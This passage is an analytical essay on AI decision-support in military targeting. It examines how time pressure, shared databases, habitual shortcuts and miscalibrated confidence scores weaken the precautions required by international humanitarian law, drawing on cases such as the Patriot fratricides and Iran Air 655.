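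If the operation can wait until tomorrow, the ten-minute check is feasible. Checking all the sites takes one shift, and it is hard to think of a military disadvantage from waiting that long that would outweigh 14 attacks on civilian sites. The unit may be able to start before the shift ends. If its aircraft can hit only 200 sites on the first day, the analysts can check those in an hour and forty minutes and do the rest while the aircraft are flying.

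Suppose the enemy will fire its missiles in an hour. The analysts have 1,200 minutes between them, enough to give 73 sites the full ten-minute check and the other 927 thirty seconds each. The commander could use the long checks on sites next to homes and schools, where a mistake would be worst. Even then, some sites can probably wait. If 900 of the thousand are fixed buildings and only 100 are launchers that might move or fire, the deadline applies only to the launchers. The unit can give the launchers the short check now and the buildings the long one later, which leaves five or six errors if the mistakes are evenly spread.

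The example doesn't count the real targets that a longer check may also reject. If the check wrongly rejected 3 percent of the 980 military sites, the enemy would keep about 29 of them. An average also doesn't show how serious each error is, since one of the four remaining sites could be an empty warehouse and another a full school.

Whether a lack of time excuses weaker verification depends largely on where the deadline comes from. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force can't use this excuse if it deliberately compressed the time for verification. That seems right where commanders chose the pace to meet a quota of strikes, and less so where the enemy set it. Many cases will fall in between, because attacking quickly can have military value even when no missile is about to launch.

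Staffing raises the same difficulty. If the US Army reaches the thousand decisions an hour it hopes for, a ten-minute check on each would occupy 167 analysts at a time. A commander with twenty analysts can't find another 147 overnight, so for that commander the check is impracticable. But the state decided months earlier to staff the cell with twenty, and its duty of constant care applied then too.

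Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that such a pace could become normal. If every unit takes thirty seconds, that may start to look like all that is feasible, and lawyers may come to excuse harm that the speed caused. They present this as a risk and do not show that a court has accepted the argument. The definition of "feasible" gives the argument some support because it refers to the circumstances at the time, but it also includes humanitarian considerations, which still apply when units work quickly.

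### Checking against the same record

The ten-minute check catches 80 percent of errors only if the analyst looks at something that can reveal them. Suppose that 15 of the 20 civilian sites are on the list because a shared database still records them as military, years after the army moved out. The software used that database, and an analyst who spends ten minutes reading it will find the same wrong entries. The check can then catch only the other five errors, and if it catches 80 percent of those, 16 civilian sites remain on the list. It takes twenty times as long as the short check and removes two more sites. A thirty-second look at a satellite picture taken that morning might remove more sites than either check.

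Repeating a check has the same weakness. Two independent checks that each catch 80 percent of errors would reduce 20 errors to four and then to fewer than one. If the second officer reads the same material as the first, the number may stay at four even though two officers have signed the file.

Wolf describes two ways a person can catch a machine's mistake. In the "human plausibility test", the operator looks at some of the data the system used and asks whether the result seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the whole process in the time available, so the test depends on the operator's judgement, training and fatigue, and on how understandable the system is. The operator can also check the result against a feature the system did not use. This is more promising, but the feature may not be useful. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly checked only that each proposed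 target was male, which would not have revealed that a man was a civilian.

An independent check therefore needs a source that could contradict the machine, such as new imagery, a different kind of sensor, or a person who knows the street. A no-strike list helps if another office keeps it up to date, but much less if that office copies from the same database. The analyst also needs to see the date and origin of each record, which Woodcock and Dorsey note are hard to question on integrated displays. During the 2026 war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the AI used beforehand carried faulty intelligence into operations faster but did not necessarily create it. They read Article 57 as requiring verification to continue over time, so a force that knows its records are out of date has trouble meeting that duty even before an analyst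 opens the file.

### Support at every step

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it without anyone intervening, whereas a decision-support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. Decision support is not necessarily safer, because it can shape the choice of targets long before the execution phase, the only phase in which autonomous weapons operate. Blanchard and Bruun leave open how far users may rely on decision support to fulfil their legal duties.

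Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, think regulators have been too relaxed about these systems. They follow the duty of precaution through the targeting cycle and find AI involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, steps that have legal consequences. Software may have shaped both the file and the ranking before a commander sees them, leaving the commander little basis for a refusal.

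In an earlier essay in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Bo and Dorsey (2024) explain how the problems reinforce one another. More nominations mean less time for each, and people under time pressure defer to machines more readily. A long list also encourages people to act when waiting would be better. Bo and Dorsey recommend tactical patience, because a staff that waits sees more and has more options. They also concede that deciding very fast endangers precautions whether or not a force uses AI.

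That concession matters because much of their argument is about tempo. A force that used the same software slowly would avoid a good part of the harm they describe, but not the errors caused by shared data or by how a system filters what people see. Their case study is the Israeli campaign in Gaza, where the facts are disputed, so it is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do.

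### Why proportionality resists calculation

After verifying the target and choosing a weapon, planners still have to consider whether the remaining harm would be excessive. Software can forecast deaths, but Dorsey's *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues against letting it make this judgement, partly for a reason close to Dill's, that technical knowledge cannot settle how many lives a target is worth. Casualty models also cover what is easy to count, such as people within the blast, and often leave out later effects, such as a hospital losing power.

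Dorsey also worries about how a number affects the people who see it. US forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The value did not define what was lawful, but Dorsey sees it as part of a habit of turning legal judgements into numerical thresholds. If the limit is ten and the forecast is six, a busy staff may feel that they have nothing more to consider. Article 57 would still require them to ask whether a smaller bomb could reduce the expected deaths to two. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

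*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* also predicts that AI will make the law's open-ended terms more mechanical. Dorsey's argument is convincing about the final weighing, but it gives no reason to avoid forecasts. A commander can't weigh the deaths without estimating them, and Dorsey wants forces to compare their estimates with the actual harm after each strike, which requires counting.

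Her argument also applies to feasibility. Wolf wants commanders to quantify a precaution's burdens and benefits. In the thousand-site example, the work comes to eleven hours for each civilian site removed. That figure makes it harder to pretend that the short check is nearly as good, but someone still has to decide whether eleven hours is too much and defend the decision.

### Whether AI can improve precautions

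Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help protect civilians, and Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports that proponents of the tools expect fewer human errors and better compliance with the law. Wolf likewise sees no intrinsic reason why using AI must produce more false targets than relying on people alone. If a reliable tool is available and cheap, leaving it switched off may even count against a commander under the duty to use available technical means.

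The most promising use is finding civilians. Software could monitor live video of a target and warn the crew when people walk into the street. A false alarm usually causes a delay. If the software misses someone, the crew is no worse off than without it, provided they are still looking themselves. But automation bias can lead them to stop looking when the software gives no warning. The software improves precautions when a force adds it to the existing watch, but may weaken them if it replaces that watch.

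The other argument, that AI frees analysts' time, is correct, but the benefit depends on how they use that time. Suppose the software in the invented example saves the unit 160 hours of searching for targets. If the analysts spend those hours on ten-minute checks, the number of civilian sites left on the list falls from 18 to four. If they nominate another thousand sites and check each one for thirty seconds, the number rises to 36, even though the software is just as accurate.

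Armed forces have a strong reason to choose the second course, since they usually buy these systems for speed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could refine targeting but judges that Israel's reported use was more about speed than accuracy. This evidence covers one military in one war, and RUSI cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems. A force that wanted to show it had taken the first course could publish how long its analysts spend on each nomination and how many they reject.

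## How repeated practice becomes a shared expectation

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that hurried checks can come to look like all that is feasible. If they are right, a norm can grow out of what people repeatedly do, without anyone arguing for it. Political scientists who study international norms have mostly described cases where people argue for a norm before it becomes common practice.

### Campaigners and crews

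Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the standard account of a norm's life cycle. It starts with "norm entrepreneurs", people who try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard. Once enough governments agree, usually about a third, the norm spreads much faster because other states want to conform and look respectable. Eventually people stop debating the norm and take it for granted. The ban on anti-personnel landmines fits this account well. About 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December.

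Bode and Huelss, in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), object that this account covers only norms that people debate in public. They argue that norms also form when armed forces design weapons, train people to use them and operate them. For example, armies had laid landmines on a large scale since the Second World War, but public debate about them began only in the 1970s, as Bode and Huelss note in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* (2024). Soldiers presumably shared some idea of the normal way to use a mine during those decades, and the life cycle does not explain where they got it.

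Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works in an organisation, such as efficiency or obedience to orders. Scholars usually assume that procedures put fundamental norms into effect, but Bode and Huelss think procedures can also determine what those norms mean. For example, governments widely agree that people must keep control over the use of force but have not settled how much control that requires. If crews routinely get a veto button and five seconds to use it, that may become the accepted meaning of "human control".

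The timing makes this plausible. Navies began operating guns that could track and engage targets automatically in the late 1970s, more than three decades before diplomats held their first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014.

The two accounts are closer than Bode and Huelss suggest. Finnemore and Sikkink also give habit and the professions a large role, and observe that professional training teaches people what to value as well as how to do a job. But they put this at the end of a norm's life cycle, after the campaign for it has succeeded. Few people have campaigned for any particular standard of checking in targeting cells, and the staff there work mostly in secret, so for them practice probably comes before the norm.

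### How a shortcut becomes the standard

Bode and Huelss write about states and weapons in general, and do not trace how repeated practice becomes a shared expectation within a single team. A hypothetical targeting cell can illustrate how this might happen.

The cell's commander lets software search drone video for vehicles. Analysts used to do this search, and now they confirm or reject the boxes the software draws. Some of this seemingly small technical decision is hard to reverse. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that designers often decide how far a person can understand and question an output, and that once a system is in use "there are limits to what can be changed".

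At first the analysts open a second video feed to check every box. They handle 100 boxes a day and find that two are wrong. Since 98 are right, they start opening the feed for only one box in ten, and now find a mistake about once every five days. Later they stop opening it at all, and find no mistakes. The software makes as many mistakes as before, but the routine seems to the analysts to work better than ever because they have stopped checking.

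Then the cell has to train forty new people. The instructor bases the course on what the experienced analysts do and mentions the second feed as something to open "if in doubt". The new analysts have never seen the two mistakes a day, so they have little reason to doubt. Berger and Luckmann described this change between generations in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). People who invent a routine know they could have done things differently, while those who come later learn it as the way things are done.

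Finally, a careful newcomer opens the second feed for every box and finishes 60 boxes a day instead of 100. The supervisor asks the newcomer to justify the extra check, but nobody asks the others why they skip it. A year earlier, an analyst would have needed an excuse for skipping it.

A bad strike could stop this process at any point, but only if someone traces the strike to the missing check. Excessive checking can become a habit in the same way. If the software's first week had gone badly, the cell might have learned to open three feeds for every box and kept doing so long after the developers had fixed the problem.

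### Drift inside organisations

Two studies of American disasters found something similar in organisations that had plenty of written rules.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, concluded that the seals still had a safety margin, and recommended accepting the risk. NASA flew again, and when new damage fell within the range the engineers had accepted, it no longer looked like a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

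In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, including those for reviewing risk. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold. Their data were incomplete and, by NASA's usual standards for technical arguments, not enough to overturn its earlier decision to accept the risk. They were in a similar position to the analyst who has to explain why the second feed is worth opening.

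Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a case in which people moved away from the written rules. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Written orders prohibited aircraft from entering the zone before fighters had searched it, but the helicopters had long been going in early because their missions required it. Inside the zone, they also kept using an electronic identification code meant for flights outside it. The fighter pilots, who expected to be first in, queried the helicopters electronically and did not get a consistent friendly reply. They flew past to identify the helicopters visually, mistook them for Iraqi ones and fired. Controllers on a US radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not intervene.

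Snook called the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Each group's adjustments made sense for its own work, but they became dangerous when the groups met, because each group assumed the others still followed the original rules.

The identification codes are the most instructive detail for machine advice. The fighters' equipment could be working properly and still mislead the pilots, because the meaning of "no friendly reply" depended on which code the helicopters were using. Similarly, a label in a targeting system may mean "checked against new imagery" to the unit that entered it and "somebody should check this" to another. A wrong target can then get through even if both units have a clear norm about how much checking is enough.

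Snook's case also suggests that practice does not always produce one shared expectation. The Army and Air Force crews had worked in the same operation for years, but their practices had diverged.

### Seconds to decide

Air defence provides the main evidence that practice has shaped a military norm. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) cites an estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that about 89 states operate air defence systems. Engineers began to automate these systems in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left people too little time to react. In the French Crotale system, software makes all the decisions in detecting and tracking a target, and the operator has limited time to override its choice of sensor.

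Bode argues that automation turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, which made their role smaller but harder. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then have to approve or stop an attack within seconds. By then they may have lost track of what is happening around them, and they may not understand how the system has classified the target. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (2023), she concludes that decades of operating this way have produced a norm that treats a minimal human role as appropriate, though she thinks nobody intended this.

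Her cases include two friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The system had tracked the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

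The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made some sense for the war the designers had in mind, in which dozens of missiles might arrive at once. Crews brought the same expectation to Iraq, where Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, the system was likely to misclassify at least one aircraft even if such errors were very rare.

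The Patriot cases support Bode's claim that training passes on a standard of reliance. They are weaker evidence that the standard arose without anyone intending it, because the Army chose the procedure and taught it.

Bode's choice of cases also limits what her air-defence research can show. It draws on the two Patriot incidents and on three airliners that air defences shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. These failures show how little some operators could do at the critical moment. But a crew that notices a false alarm and holds fire rarely makes the news, so these cases cannot show how often supervision works.

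One objection is that operators have only seconds to act because of physics, not because of a norm. A sailor facing a sea-skimming missile may accept a veto button as the best available option without thinking it would be good enough elsewhere. Bode could reply that people chose to fight at machine speed and designed the operator's role around that choice. This reply is convincing for a targeting cell whose commanders set its pace, but less so for a ship under attack.

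The argument also applies to loitering munitions, whose users often have more time. At least 15 militaries have these expendable drones, which circle over an area until they find a target. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours, so the scene may change considerably after launch. Most manufacturers say that a person supervises the attack, but many of the drones seem able to attack without supervision. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 in this way. Its manufacturer, STM, said an operator always carries out the mission, though it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode argues that building in this ability already shows some acceptance of weaker human control. That may be true, but it does not show how crews use the drones.

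### Two readings of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced combat system. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code.

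Bode lists the case among failures partly caused by the interaction between people and a complex system. Some details support that reading. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to find it on a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The system had also changed the airliner's track number and later given the old number to another aircraft that was descending. That may explain why someone who asked about the old number got the wrong answer. On this reading, the crew needed a better display and more time.

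Kahn and colleagues, by contrast, count it as algorithm aversion, which implies that the crew should have trusted the machine more. The Navy's investigation partly supports this reading. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that people under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

The algorithm-aversion reading slightly oversimplifies what happened. Aegis held data from which a calm person could have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner, but it did not identify it as one. Crew members who misread the screen never took in what it showed, so they did not reject it. The clearest rejection was of a colleague's advice, when one officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight and the captain acknowledged the warning but went ahead.

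Depending on which reading it adopts, an armed force may teach that people should have more time to question the system, or that they should believe the system over a frightened operator. People often take the first lesson from Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of a nuclear attack was a false alarm and, as Bode and Huelss recount, did not report it to his superiors. But no one could have known from a general rule about trusting computers that Petrov's system was wrong and the data on the Vincennes were right.

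### Can a hidden practice be shared?

Bode defines norms as shared understandings, but she also says many of the practices behind them are secret. This raises the question of how people can share an expectation that nobody states in public.

How repeated practice becomes a shared expectation is fairly easy to explain within a profession. Patriot crews can see what other crews do, even though the public cannot, and they attend the same schools and use the same manuals. Allies that buy the same system often get the training with it. Shared expectations between rivals are harder to explain. The United States and Russia both have ship-mounted guns with fully automatic modes, but each may have developed them independently in response to the same threat. Two navies with the same practice share a norm only if each has some idea of what the other considers proper.

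Public talks may be one way that repeated practice becomes a shared expectation. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, studied how participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons dealt with existing systems. Some ignored these systems, some distanced the debate from them, and some cited them with approval. When a delegation cites its air defences as a good example of human control, it turns its existing practice into a public standard.

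Silence is harder to interpret. In her article on use-of-force norms, Bode treats the failure to scrutinise air defences as helping to affirm the norm, but says that states' silence about targeted killing only adds to the uncertainty. She could answer that the UN delegates were discussing human control, so their silence about the most relevant examples means more than silence does elsewhere. That is reasonable, but it makes some delegates' approval of existing systems much better evidence than other delegates' silence.

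### When a habit counts as a norm

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the usual distinction between a habit and a rule in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Everyone in a group might go to the cinema on Saturday nights out of habit, without anyone thinking it wrong to stay at home. When a group has a rule, its members criticise those who break it and consider the criticism justified.

By that test, the fact that 89 states operate air defences shows at most a widespread habit. Showing a norm would require evidence of criticism, such as crews mocking a colleague for double-checking or officers marking someone down for being slow. Bode's published case contains little such evidence and is based mainly on how the systems work and how they have failed. For AI decision support, it relies largely on public reporting about the United States, Ukraine and Gaza.

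Bode and Huelss define norms more broadly, to include what people regard as normal as well as what they regard as right. In their 2024 essay, they accept that researchers usually cannot separate the two in practice, and that how the normal becomes the normative needs further study. This is the weakest point in the theory, because showing that one has become the other requires telling them apart.

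They could fairly reply that people rarely state expectations they take for granted, so a lack of recorded criticism proves little. They suggest using interviews and direct observation to study practices that leave no public record. Secrecy makes both methods difficult in a targeting cell, though an armed force could use them to study itself.

### What would count against the theory

A theory of this kind can easily become impossible to refute. If a practice continues, supporters can say that it has become a norm, and if it changes, that a new practice is creating a new one.

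Bode found that only seven states regularly carry out targeted killings, and concluded that this was too few to indicate a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Her conclusion is more cautious than the 2018 article's claim that the American drone programme had already set new precedents for appropriate killing. Her test of how many states take part can therefore rule cases out, although she gives no number that would be enough. Whether a practice can become law is a separate question with its own requirements.

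Bode and Huelss report some resistance, which also counts against the theory. Armed forces are built around control, and the US military cancelled several autonomous-weapon programmes after spending heavily on them, partly because it was culturally reluctant to leave attack decisions to software. Bode and Huelss nevertheless expected the advantages of speed to overcome this reluctance. They may be right, but soldiers clearly do not judge what is appropriate by efficiency alone.

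Bode and Huelss do not claim that practice always defeats debate. They describe four ways in which the two can interact. Public debate may condemn a practice, approve it or ignore it, or states may split and follow conflicting standards, as they have over nuclear weapons. The landmine ban is an example of the first, since it changed a decades-old practice, at least among the states that joined. Bode wants something similar for human control. She recommends that governments specify what each person in the process is there to do, whether that is to correct the machine, stop it in an emergency, slow the decision down or answer for the result. An analyst who is there to correct the machine needs time and a second source, while one who is there only to answer for the result could be given neither and still be blamed.

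A drop in the pace of work would give a fairly clean test of whether short checks have become a norm in a targeting cell. Suppose analysts spend thirty seconds on each target during a month of heavy fighting, and then the fighting dies down. If they go back to ten-minute checks without being told to, the short check was only a response to pressure. It has become a norm if they keep to thirty seconds despite having hours to spare, and ask a colleague who takes ten minutes what the problem is.

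## How software design and confidence scores shape what seems reasonable

The habits of a targeting cell depend partly on its software. If a "confirm" button sits next to a confidence score of 0.94, and the source video is three menus away, analysts will probably watch the video less often, though nobody has told them to. In her Lieber Institute article, Klaudia Klonowska argues that lawyers focus too much on the commander's own experience and values. On her account, a reasonable decision comes from people, software and procedures together. An armed force therefore has to design the whole system well, and can't count on a sensible person making the final decision.

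### From the sensor to the decision

Sensors record only part of what happens. Satellites take pictures at intervals, drones come down to recharge, and heavy rain interrupts voice recordings. If a truck delivers water between two satellite passes, the imagery won't show it.

A model then selects from what the sensors recorded. In Klonowska's example, software processes thousands of photographs and shows analysts only the few in which it recognises a missile vehicle. Other programs flag anything unusual, such as ships off the standard shipping routes. A ship might leave its route to smuggle weapons or to avoid a storm, and the software would flag it the same way in both cases.

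The display affects how people understand the result. The same detection could appear as a red icon labelled "launcher" or a grey one labelled "vehicle, type uncertain".

Klonowska thinks people are more likely to question a recommendation when the software offers several courses of action than when it offers one. This is plausible, though she cites no experiment. It also depends on what the options are, since software could offer three ways to bomb a building today without including the option of waiting until tomorrow.

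Finally, someone has to decide in the time that remains. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes US admiral Brad Cooper as saying that people will always make the final decision, and that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". Klonowska worries that a constant flow of recommendations makes ignoring any of them feel risky. A checklist would help in principle, but staff need time to go through it.

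### Tinkering with systems in use

*Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska's doctoral thesis (2026), compares the promises made for these systems with the experience of people who work with them. She conducted sixteen interviews between January 2022 and August 2024, mostly with American and Dutch military practitioners. The full text is under embargo until March 2028, and for now her findings are public only through the abstract, the published front and back matter, and interviews she has given. These sources give her conclusions but little of what the practitioners told her, so outsiders can't yet judge how common each problem she identifies was.

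Klonowska uses "techno-legal tinkering" to describe the constant modifying and retraining of AI models, which also changes legal norms. Training data rarely match the battlefield, so engineers keep adjusting the systems, sometimes at the front. The adjustments are necessary, but the promise of a better version makes it easier to tolerate the faults of the present one. "I think we have already accepted AI's flaws without realising it," Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam. Suppose a model confuses water tankers with launchers in snow. The engineers promise a fix next month, and the cell keeps using the model. By the time the fix arrives, users have found another fault and are waiting for another fix. The cell has then worked with the errors all winter without anyone deciding that the error rate was acceptable.

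She also studied the combined display, which its promoters call a "single pane of glass" because it puts many data streams on one screen. Her case is Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experimented with unmanned vessels and AI. The unit's display looked simple, but it relied on interdependent systems from many private companies. An analyst who sees a wrong icon may not know whose sensor or model produced it.

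In another chapter, Klonowska examines attempts to encode reasonableness in software and concludes that the results are neither objective nor reasonable, because developers build in their own choices when they select data and design the model. Suppose a developer asks a thousand people whether a strike expected to kill six civilians is acceptable, and trains a model on the answers. The developer has still decided whom to ask, how to describe the target and how large a majority counts as a yes. Klonowska argues that such choices shift authority over what counts as reasonable towards the people who build the systems.

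### What a confidence score measures

Many image-recognition models give each possible label a raw number, then convert these numbers into scores that add up to one. Suppose a model gives "launcher" a 3 and "tanker" a 1. The usual formula, called softmax, gives "launcher" a score of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. With raw numbers of 6 and 2, the label would be the same but the score would be about 0.98. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that such scores follow the basic rules of probability, but that the formula does not ensure they match how often the model is right.

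A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a detector that is correct about 80 percent of the time when it assigns a score of 0.8. Engineers can check calibration by taking detections with known answers, grouping them by score, and counting how many in each group are correct. If the scores are too high, a common remedy called temperature scaling divides the raw numbers behind them by a constant. For example, if raw numbers of 6 and 2 for two possible labels produce a score of 0.98, dividing both by two lowers the score to 0.88 and leaves the label unchanged. Engineers choose the constant using test data, so the remedy assumes that later images will resemble the test images.

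Suppose a calibrated system has found 500 vehicles that might be launchers, and it scores 200 of them at about 0.9 and the other 300 at about 0.7. If the unit sets its threshold at 0.9, its list contains about 180 launchers and 20 errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds about 210 launchers and 90 errors. The list then has about 390 launchers and 110 errors, which is more than twice as many launchers but more than five times as many errors.

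The scores do help the unit decide where to look, since 90 of the 110 errors are in the lower group. In fifty hours, analysts could give each of the 300 vehicles in that group a ten-minute check. If the display showed 500 identical boxes, analysts who spent the same fifty hours on 300 chosen at random would come across only about 66 of the errors.

Calibration alone does not make a score useful in this way. A system that scored all 500 vehicles at 0.78 would be perfectly calibrated, because 78 percent of them are launchers, but its scores would give analysts no reason to check one vehicle before another.

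The score also does not measure legal doubt. In Cakmak's interview *Klaudia Klonowska* (2025), Klonowska points out that "confidence" in law might mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, whereas a confidence score is a statistical estimate of how likely an object is to be, say, a tank. A score of 0.9 for "launcher" does not indicate whether civilians are sheltering beside the launcher.

### How people respond to the number

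According to Klonowska's thesis summary, armed forces have trouble interpreting confidence scores, and users often find them frustrating, a complaint one of her headings quotes as "Just Tell Me if it's Right". Some forces have tried setting the confidence threshold in advance so that users reject the system less often. This simplifies the screen, but if it also hides the scores, analysts can no longer tell results scored 0.7 from those scored 0.9.

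Klonowska told Cakmak that states are working on "trust calibration" projects meant to minimise rejection. This is a strange use of "calibration", since well-calibrated users would reject a poor system more.

People can learn to correct for misleading scores, at least in a laboratory. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers 2026), 200 people judged over fifty rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using little more than its confidence score. The AI was right half the time. Participants who saw overconfident scores accepted 62 percent of the wrong answers at first, but only 19 percent in the last ten rounds. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants failed to adapt.

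These participants learned after every round whether they had judged correctly, but targeting staff may wait weeks to find out what they hit, or never find out. If the model changes in the meantime, what they have learned about its scores may no longer apply.

The evidence is mixed on whether confidence scores improve decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI that showed its confidence. In its own question-answering study, however, confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions. None of this research took place in a targeting cell,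 but it suggests that designers should show the evidence for a label along with its confidence score.

### When the field differs from the test

Now suppose the unit moves to a cloudier region, where the system again scores 200 vehicles at about 0.9 and 300 at about 0.7. The screen looks the same as before, but now only 75 percent of the first group and half of the second are launchers. The list contains 50 errors from the first group and 150 from the second, so 200 of the 500 vehicles are not launchers.

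Scores can also mislead in perfect weather, because even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the targets it nominates when real targets are rare. Suppose half the vehicles in the test images were launchers, and nine in ten vehicles that scored 0.9 were launchers. If only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher in the field, only about one in twelve vehicles with that score will be a launcher, even if the model distinguishes launchers from other vehicles equally well.

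Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how reliable the confidence scores of 16 image models remain when images get worse. They used nine sets of satellite and aerial pictures and added simulated cloud and other damage. On two of the sets, where every model received the same kind of colour image, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 in clean pictures. At the third level of cloud, it was 0.44 for models trained on satellite or aerial imagery and 0.25 for general-purpose ones. At the highest level, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but the models were still so confident that a rule to set aside low-confidence answers would have removed almost none.

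Neither temperature scaling nor combining several models solved the problem. Another method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The pictures were civilian and the damage simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to Maven or any other military system. But Lehmann and colleagues also reviewed 152 papers introducing such models and found that none reported how well the model's scores were calibrated. An armed force choosing a model from that literature would not know how often a score of 0.9 was correct, even on clear images.

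Correcting a detector's confidence scores may still leave it worse at finding objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses research on road cameras in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still became worse at locating objects. It also discusses a study in which a detector used on unfamiliar data failed mainly by missing objects. A bus that the software misses gets no score, so no threshold will bring it to an analyst's attention.

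*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which larger models, trained on more data, tended to be more accurate and better calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. Newer military systems may have improved for the same reasons, but an armed force would have to test them in its own conditions to know.

### When the model changes

A software update can suddenly cause the same problem. Suppose engineers release a new version to fix an unrelated fault, and half of the 300 vehicles that used to score 0.7 now score 0.9. The threshold stays at 0.9, but the list grows from 200 vehicles to 350 and the number of errors from 20 to 65. A commander who was told that one in ten would be wrong now has a list on which nearly one in five is wrong.

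Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately, and that a small change to the code can have large effects. Human Rights Watch adds that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess these systems. A unit could keep a set of recent local images whose contents have been confirmed, and test every new version on them before use. Confirming the contents is difficult because someone may have to reach a wreck or find a witness in enemy-held territory to establish what a vehicle was.

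### Woodcock on legal reasoning

In the thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, also under embargo until March 2028, Taylor Kate Woodcock (2026) examines how machine learning changes the way military practitioners reason about the law. Woodcock treats law as something people practise by applying open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive" to particular cases. A decision-support system leaves the decision to practitioners but affects which choices they see. According to the abstract, this can alter legal reasoning in three ways.

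One effect of AI software is that people come to understand the facts differently. A model uses whatever feature helps it predict, whether or not that feature is legally relevant. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock describes a system that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs but was relying on the snow behind the wolves. A model could similarly learn to associate launchers with parking under trees, and then label a farmer's truck parked there as a launcher.

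Machine learning also brings numbers into judgements that the law leaves qualitative, and it can change how people apply legal categories. In Woodcock's example, AI is more likely to identify a middle-aged man walking down a road as a target than a woman on the same road. If analysts see enough such labels, they may start to treat resemblance to previous targets as evidence that someone is a combatant. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* similarly argues that outputs can influence how people categorise someone under the law even when the software assigns no legal status.

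A reasonable mistake about a target is not necessarily unlawful. Woodcock's most important warning is that an AI system's errors could come to count as reasonable, because a commander may know that the system makes errors without being able to foresee which outputs are wrong. In the invented example, the commander expects 20 errors among the 200 vehicles scored at 0.9. Each mistaken strike has a 90 percent score behind it, but the 20 mistakes were predictable before the first aircraft took off.

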